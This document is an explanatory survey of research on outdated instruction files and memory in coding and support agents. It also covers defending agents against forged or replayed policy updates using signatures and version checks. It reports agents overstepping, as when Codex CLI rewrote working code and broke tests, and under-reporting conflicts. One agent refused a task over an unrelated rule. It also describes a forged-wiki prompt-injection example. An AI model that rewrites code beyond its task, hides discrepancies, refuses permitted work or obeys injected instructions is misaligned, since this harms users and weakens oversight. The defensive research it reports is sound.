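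A fixed channel puts the new limit in front of the agent on every call, so the agent doesn't have to find the change. The results on full histories in MEME suggest that models will still often miss how the change affects an old workflow. The channel also makes automatic links less informative. If the limit is in view whenever the agent writes a note, every note appears to depend on it, and lowering the limit would flag every note in the store. Software that enforces the limit would still stop Friday's order, whichever memory produced it.

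## Which source may overrule a stored instruction

A fixed channel delivers its text whether or not anyone has kept it up to date. Coding agents load their instruction files this way at the start of every session. Researchers have measured how often those files are wrong and how agents handle the errors. Some also tested a remedy in which the agent trusts what it finds in the project over what it reads in the file.

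### How often instruction files are out of date

Companies rarely revise their AI configuration files. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 441 private code repositories at 27 companies. Of these repositories, 217 contained AI configuration files, and 73.8% of the files never changed after somebody added them. Some files were still new, because the histories covered about 14 months. The percentage doesn't show how many files are wrong, since an old file can still be correct.

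*Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) gives a second figure that comes closer to measuring errors. Treude and Baltes ran an existing documentation checker on the instruction files of 356 public repositories. It flags names, such as functions or file paths, that were in the code when the instruction file first entered the repository but are no longer there. The checker flagged at least one name in 82 repositories (23.0%), but the median affected repository had only one, and flagged names made up 1.27% of those the checker could verify. One of the researchers inspected 50 flagged names and found 32 real errors, 12 false alarms and 6 unclear cases. The checker also misses names added to the file later, so the true share of affected repositories could be higher or lower. Treude and Baltes treat 23.0% as a sign that such checking is feasible, not as a precise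 estimate.

In the largest study, *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) checked 41,090 mentions of files and folders in 3,346 open-source projects and estimated that 2.2% were wrong. By the end of the study, people or their agents had fixed 61% of the mentions that became outdated when a file or folder moved, mostly in the same change that moved it. The rest tended to stay wrong for months.

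Ghimire and Damian also checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others. The code already broke at least 33 of these rules (18%) when they were written. In 26 of the 33 cases, all the offending code was older than the project's first instruction file, so these rules hadn't gone out of date. In the examples the two researchers examined, the team seemed to be describing the program it wanted.

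### One sentence that reverses the outcome

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, tested what agents do when the instruction file and the code disagree. They built 40 small Python projects in which the file prescribes one convention and all the existing code uses another. In one project, the file calls for status messages with the "print" command, while the code uses the "logging" library. Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 5.5) and OpenAI's Codex CLI (running GPT-6 Sol) then added a feature to each project.

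The feature requests didn't mention conventions, but each feature required four or five choices between the file's convention and the code's. The choices covered 16 topics, such as how to store amounts of money. For each topic, the file's convention in some projects was the code's convention in others, so a model's own preferences couldn't favour either side.

Each agent worked on every project four times, twice with the project unchanged and twice with a sentence added to the user's personal instruction file, for a total of 320 runs. The added sentence was an instruction to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" if documentation and code disagreed, and to list every inconsistency in the final reply. Without the sentence, 90.1% of choices followed the instruction file and 4.2% followed the code. With it, 91.4% followed the code.

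| | Claude Code | Claude Code with the sentence | Codex CLI | Codex CLI with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 of 80 | 0 |
| Runs in which all tests passed | 100% | 100% | 78.8% | 100% |

Claude Code noticed nearly every conflict between the instruction file and the existing code, but followed the file anyway. In one reply it listed four existing modules that "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the code were at fault. Codex CLI rarely mentioned a conflict, and in a quarter of its runs it rewrote working code to match the file. Those rewrites removed a median of 198 lines, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of the 20 runs.

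The files are outdated by design, but Xu and Wu don't describe anything in the projects that would show an agent which source is older. If a team had decided last week to replace "logging" with "print", it would have the same file and the same code, and an agent that followed the file would be right. Ghimire and Damian's results suggest that this situation is common. One project's instruction file bans a component library called MUI because the team is "actively removing it". When the ban was written, the code had 132 imports that violated it, and the number later fell to 74. An agent with Xu and Wu's sentence in its instructions might well have added another MUI import.

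The experiment can't measure that downside, because in every project the code was right and the file was wrong. Asking for a list of inconsistencies is useful whichever one is wrong, because it lets a person decide between them.

### Does the instruction hierarchy explain it?

Xu and Wu attribute their result to the instruction hierarchy. The agent software places the instruction file in a user message, which models treat as an instruction, while the code arrives as the output of a file-reading tool, which ranks at the bottom of the hierarchy. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a dataset for training models to respect this hierarchy. Training on it raised GPT-5-Mini's average robustness from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 benchmarks. If Xu and Wu are right, the training that protects an agent from commands hidden in a web page also keeps the code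 from overruling an outdated line in the agent's instruction file.

If their explanation is right, an agent should follow the file even after it notices the conflict, and adding a sentence that also ranks as an instruction should reverse the outcome. Both predictions held, but a simpler explanation leads to the same predictions. The file contains an explicit request and the code contains only examples, and agents may prefer an explicit request to an example regardless of how each one reached them. The added sentence would still reverse the outcome, because it is also an explicit request.

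Separating the two explanations would require moving the same text from one channel to the other. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) came close in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* by putting a written standard in an ordinary project file, STYLE.md, which agents presumably read with the same tool as the code. The agents still followed the standard in every contested decision in 39 trials, even when it required plainly worse code, such as storing money as decimal fractions instead of whole cents.

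That counts against the simplest version of the hierarchy explanation, since the standard and the code seem to have had the same rank. But it doesn't rule the explanation out, because the tasks told agents to reread the standard, and an instruction to consult a file can give the file authority. Under OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, for example, a user who asks a coding assistant for a feature implicitly authorises it to follow the project's AGENTS and README files. Mohammadi and colleagues do not settle on a cause.

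Rank can't be the only factor, because the file always had the same rank, yet Claude Code followed it in fewer than half of its choices about money and about configuration. A better test would be to run Xu and Wu's projects on GPT-5-Mini before and after the training that Guo and colleagues describe. If the hierarchy makes models follow outdated files, GPT-5-Mini should follow them more often after the training.

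Mohammadi and colleagues also compared a correct standard, no standard and a wrong one. Agents wrote the better form in 100% of decisions with the correct standard, 33% with none and 0% with the wrong one. They conclude that deleting an outdated convention file is better than leaving it in place. The 33% is also informative about Xu and Wu's sentence. Agents with no standard copied the good code around them only a third of the time, so the sentence probably does more than cancel the outdated file. It also tells agents to imitate the code, which they don't reliably do on their own. (The two studies used different projects, so this comparison is loose.)

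### When the project shows that a line is wrong

An agent gets no error message when it uses the wrong convention, but it usually gets one when it tries to open a missing folder. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied the second situation in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, using three outdated lines from real open-source projects. The lines gave a test command, a procedure for adding a component, and the location of some code, and in each case the files had since moved. Across 732 runs, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fixed 22 bugs with each line left outdated, corrected or removed. The table shows how many runs used the old path.

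| Line | Left outdated | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Procedure | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Code location | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The zeros in the last row suggest that an outdated line matters only when a task leads the agent to it. They don't show that outdated locations are harmless, because none of the tasks in that row needed the code that the line pointed to.

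The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run under every condition, so measuring task success would not have revealed the problem. The old test command was the most misleading line. It ran no tests because its folder no longer existed, but the way the agents shortened its output made the computer report success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, the first check of the finished fix ran no tests.

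Correcting a line worked better than deleting it. When the procedure was missing, agents sometimes guessed the old folder from the structure of the code. When the test command was missing, Sonnet needed 7.8 tool calls per task, as many as with the outdated command and two more than with the corrected one, because it had to work out how to run the tests. Mohammadi and colleagues also found that a correct standard worked much better than none.

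Agents rarely passed on what they had learned. In 130 of the 133 runs where an agent used an old path, it later found the current one, but it mentioned the mismatch in its final reply in only 21. No agent corrected an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. The tasks hadn't asked for corrections, but without them the next agent will read the same outdated line.

### Rules that outlive the fault they were written for

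People also write rules to stop a model from repeating a mistake that a newer model may not make. Such a rule becomes unnecessary but not false, so neither the code nor an error message will contradict it.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, looked for rules like this in a personal repository that three AI tools edited every day. The study recorded 118 agent failures, then replayed five of them on Claude Sonnet 5.5, three times with the fix and three times without it. In one of these failures, an agent quoted a decision that a later log entry had reversed. The fix was a written rule to check the newest entry first, but Sonnet did this in all three runs without the rule.

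That was the only completed replay on the current model that tested a written rule by removing it. Two other failures didn't recur, but those replays are weak evidence about whether the fixes are still needed. In one, a written ban on the same mistake was still in place, and in the other, the agent never reached the command the fix would have blocked. Another failure, leaving outdated counts in the documentation, recurred in all three runs without its automatic check and in neither of the two runs that completed the task with the check. The agent refused the last task because of an unrelated rule about deadlines.

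Three runs can't show that a model has stopped making a mistake. But Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's practical suggestion, to label each rule with the model that made it necessary and a retest date, doesn't depend on these results. The 30 replays took ten minutes and cost about $3.55, so a company could easily run a similar test whenever it changes models.

A test like this gives the rule's owner a reason to retire it. The agent shouldn't drop the rule on its own, because following an unnecessary rule usually does little harm, while ignoring one that still matters could do a lot.

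### Descriptions and rules

Observing a project can show that a stored description is wrong, but it can't overrule a stored rule. An agent can check the description "The tests are in tests/ifds" by looking for the folder. For a rule such as "Never write customers' card numbers to a log", the code shows only whether people have obeyed it, and the rule still applies even if a thousand lines break it.

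Xu and Wu also distinguish descriptions of existing code from decisions about new code, and they propose training models to check the descriptions against the code. The wording of a line often doesn't show which kind it is. For example, "Use print() for progress messages" is phrased as a command, but it may record either how the code looked when somebody wrote the line or a decision about how new code should look. Ghimire and Damian found that instruction files mix the two in one list. They suggest that a team with an unfinished change should write down the goal, the current exceptions and the direction of the change.

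| Line | What the agent finds | What the agent can reasonably do |
|---|---|---|
| "The tests are in tests/ifds" | The folder has moved | Use the new folder and report the error |
| "Use print() for progress messages" | The existing code uses logging | Look for a record of the team's decision, and otherwise ask or state which convention it chose |
| "Never import server code into the client" | Some older files already do | Follow the rule in new code and report the exceptions |
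| "Ask a manager before refunding more than $500" | Past refunds skipped this step | Ask the manager |

Xu and Wu's sentence doesn't make this distinction. It refers to conventions, but an agent could easily apply it to a security rule that older code breaks. The experiment didn't test this case, since all 16 topics were ordinary coding choices. A safer version would cover only style and structure and exempt rules about security, personal data, money and approvals, but it would need its own test.

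If breaking a rule could repeal it, agents would also gradually weaken the rules, because each violation would leave another example for the next agent to copy.

Evidence can still undermine the reason for a rule. If Priya may approve orders only while the finance director is away, and the agent learns that the director is back, it should ask the director whether Priya's permission still applies.

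In the refund case, records of colleagues granting refunds on day 75 don't extend the 60-day period. A new policy page does, but only because the shop's managers issued it. An agent that reads a new rule therefore has to find out who issued it.

### Forged updates and replayed ones

If the shop's agent accepts any page that announces a new refund period, anybody who can get a page into the agent's document store can change the period. An attacker could write a false update, but reusing a real one may be easier. If the shop once allowed 90 days and later cut the period to 60, the attacker could resubmit the outdated 90-day page, which has the right layout, wording and author because it is genuine. Security engineers call this a rollback attack. In a freeze attack, the attacker blocks the new page so that the agent never sees it and keeps using the old one.

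An agent can't protect itself by preferring text that looks recent. Hu and Ramachandran misled a small model by making an outdated note look newer and more credible. Checking a memory against the page it cites doesn't help either if an attacker controls the page.

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec contains an example of a forged update. A user asks the assistant to follow new security procedures on the company's internal wiki. An attacker has altered the page, which now mixes ordinary policy with instructions to turn off two-factor authentication and give administrator access to outside accounts. The assistant should point out that these instructions contradict normal security practice, and ask the user to confirm them before changing anything.

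The example is hard because the user told the assistant to follow the page. The usual rule that tool output has no authority therefore doesn't settle whether to obey it, and the assistant has to judge the content. Judging the content works here because the instructions are so strange, but a false page that changed the refund period from 60 days to 90 would look normal. Asking the user may not help, since the user might open the same page and confirm what it contains. A better check would be to contact the IT department some other way.

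The example also describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and isn't a test of whether they do.

### How software updates solve the same problem

Computers that install updates over the internet face the same attacks, and engineers have developed defences that don't depend on judging the content. The Update Framework, an open specification, combines several of these defences and is meant to limit the damage even if an attacker controls the download server or steals some of the signing keys.

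The basic tool is the digital signature, a code that someone computes from a text using a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that text. If an attacker changes even one character, the check fails.

The framework divides the work among four signed files, each of which has a rough equivalent in a company's policies.

| Signed file | What it contains | Equivalent in the shop |
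|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys that may sign each of the other files | A list of who owns which policy |
| Targets | A fingerprint of every approved file | A fingerprint of the refund policy, signed by the head of support |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of the files that belong together | A list of the policy versions now in force |
| Timestamp | A pointer to the latest snapshot, with a short expiry time | A note, signed again every day, that confirms which list is current |

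The "fingerprint" is a short code that changes if anybody alters the file. For each signed file *u*, the checks come down to three conditions:

$$\text{accept }u \iff \lvert S_u\cap K\rvert\ge h,\quad v_u\ge n,\quad t<e_u$$

Here $S_u$ is the set of keys that validly signed the file, *K* is the set of keys allowed to sign it, and *h* is how many of those keys must sign. The file's version number is $v_u$, and *n* is the highest version the computer has accepted. The current time is *t*, and the file expires at $e_u$.

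Suppose the 90-day policy was version 7 and the 60-day policy is version 8. If an attacker replays the 90-day page, its signature is still valid, but the shop's software has already recorded version 8 and rejects anything lower. If the shop really does go back to 90 days, it publishes the old text again as version 9. The version number lets the software tell an old PDF from a real reversal, which Yadav proved is impossible from the values and their order alone.

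The timestamp stops a freeze attack, which version numbers can't do because version 8 never reaches the agent. When the attacker blocks new files, yesterday's timestamp expires, and the software can detect that its policy may be out of date. It should then pass refund decisions to a person instead of continuing to apply the last policy it received. Only the confirmation expires quickly, so a refund rule can stay in force for years if the shop confirms it every day.

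The snapshot shows which versions belong together, which prevents a less obvious attack. The new refund policy and last year's list of exceptions may both be genuine, but an agent that combined them would apply a set of rules the shop never had.

### Where these defences can fail

A signature shows who approved a text, so it is only as reliable as the approval process. If the shop's wiki automatically signed every page an editor saved, an attacker with a stolen password would get a valid signature. Somebody therefore has to approve the policy in a separate step, and important policies should need approval from two people, which is the purpose of the number *h*.

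An attacker who obtains enough keys can do lasting damage by publishing version 1,000,000, which makes every real update look old. The Update Framework recovers by replacing the stolen keys through the root file and discarding the version numbers signed with them.

The software also has to store *n*. A newly installed agent has no record of version 8, so it would accept a replayed version 7 whose signed files hadn't expired. The shop should therefore keep the highest version number in a shared system, so that resetting an agent's memory doesn't erase it.

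An ordinary program must do the checks, because a language model can't verify a signature by reading it. The words "signed by the IT department" at the end of a page don't prove who wrote it. Models can even miscopy a version number, as some did in Zheng and colleagues' database experiment.

Signatures don't cover derived copies. If a shop signs its refund policy and an agent derives the lesson "be firm with late refund requests" from it, that lesson is unsigned. The safest approach is to let the agent use unsigned notes as background but never to change a rule.

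Daily confirmation also means that if the signing system breaks down over a weekend, every refund has to wait for a person, even when nobody is attacking. A small shop might reasonably choose a confirmation that lasts a week and accept that a freeze attack could work for that long.

### What researchers have tested on agents

The evidence on agents is mostly about ranking sources rather than verifying updates. After Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini to respect the instruction hierarchy, it got the maximum score on an internal OpenAI test of prompt injection against agents. The attacks in that test were fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can adapt. The model's improvement to 94.1% is an average over benchmarks that also included attacks written by people. The support agents in Context2Agent Bench also ignored a hidden command, but the command was crude.

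Neither result covers a well-made forgery of a policy that the agent is supposed to follow. Better training in the hierarchy might not help, because the agent has a legitimate reason to treat the forged page as authoritative, as it does with the compromised wiki.

The evidence for version checks is narrower. They worked in Zheng and colleagues' experiment when the surrounding program handled the version number, but that experiment tested ordinary updates, not attacks. Signatures, expiring confirmations and protection against rollback are well established for software packages, but they don't seem to have been comparably tested on an AI agent's instructions, so the case for using them there rests on the similarity of the two problems.

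Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository shows how named ownership can work day to day. Agents could freely add log entries, but they needed the owner's explicit approval to change a rule, a set of task instructions or an automatic check. No attacker tested that policy. A separate program that blocked dangerous commands stopped all four attempts to overwrite the shared history by force, but it missed some dangerous commands that agents wrote in unusual forms. It also blocked a harmless edit that only quoted a forbidden command.

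### Letting unverified evidence raise a question

An agent that accepts only signed updates will keep refusing the customer on day 45 until somebody signs the new policy. If it also accepts unsigned updates, a forged one can fool it. A compromise is to let unverified text stop the agent from acting but never authorise a different action. When the agent finds an unsigned page with a 60-day period, it passes the case to a person and reports that two sources disagree, instead of refusing the customer or paying.

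An attacker could still plant false pages to waste the staff's time, but couldn't get a refund that way. The compromise is too slow for small matters. Under OpenAI's 2025 guidance on instructions in tool output, the model should follow instructions that are clearly intended and low-risk, ask about those that might be intended but could do serious harm, and otherwise make its best guess and state the assumption plainly.

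This depends on agents reporting conflicts, which they don't do consistently unless asked. Codex CLI rarely did so without Xu and Wu's sentence requesting it, and most of the agents in Mehtiyev and colleagues' experiment, which received no such request, didn't report the conflicts. An operator can get much of the sentence's benefit with less risk by keeping the request to report inconsistencies and leaving out the order to follow the code.

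Scheduled audits can find some of the conflicts that no task reaches. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi had three models search the repository three times each for 47 known outdated statements. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best, finding about half of them per run, and at least 93% of what each run reported was correct. Together, the nine runs found 30 of the 37 statements that contradicted another current file, but only 2 of the 5 detectable only from the project's history. An audit will therefore tend to miss a withdrawn rule when no current document mentions the change, so whoever withdraws the rule should also record the withdrawal where agents will read it.
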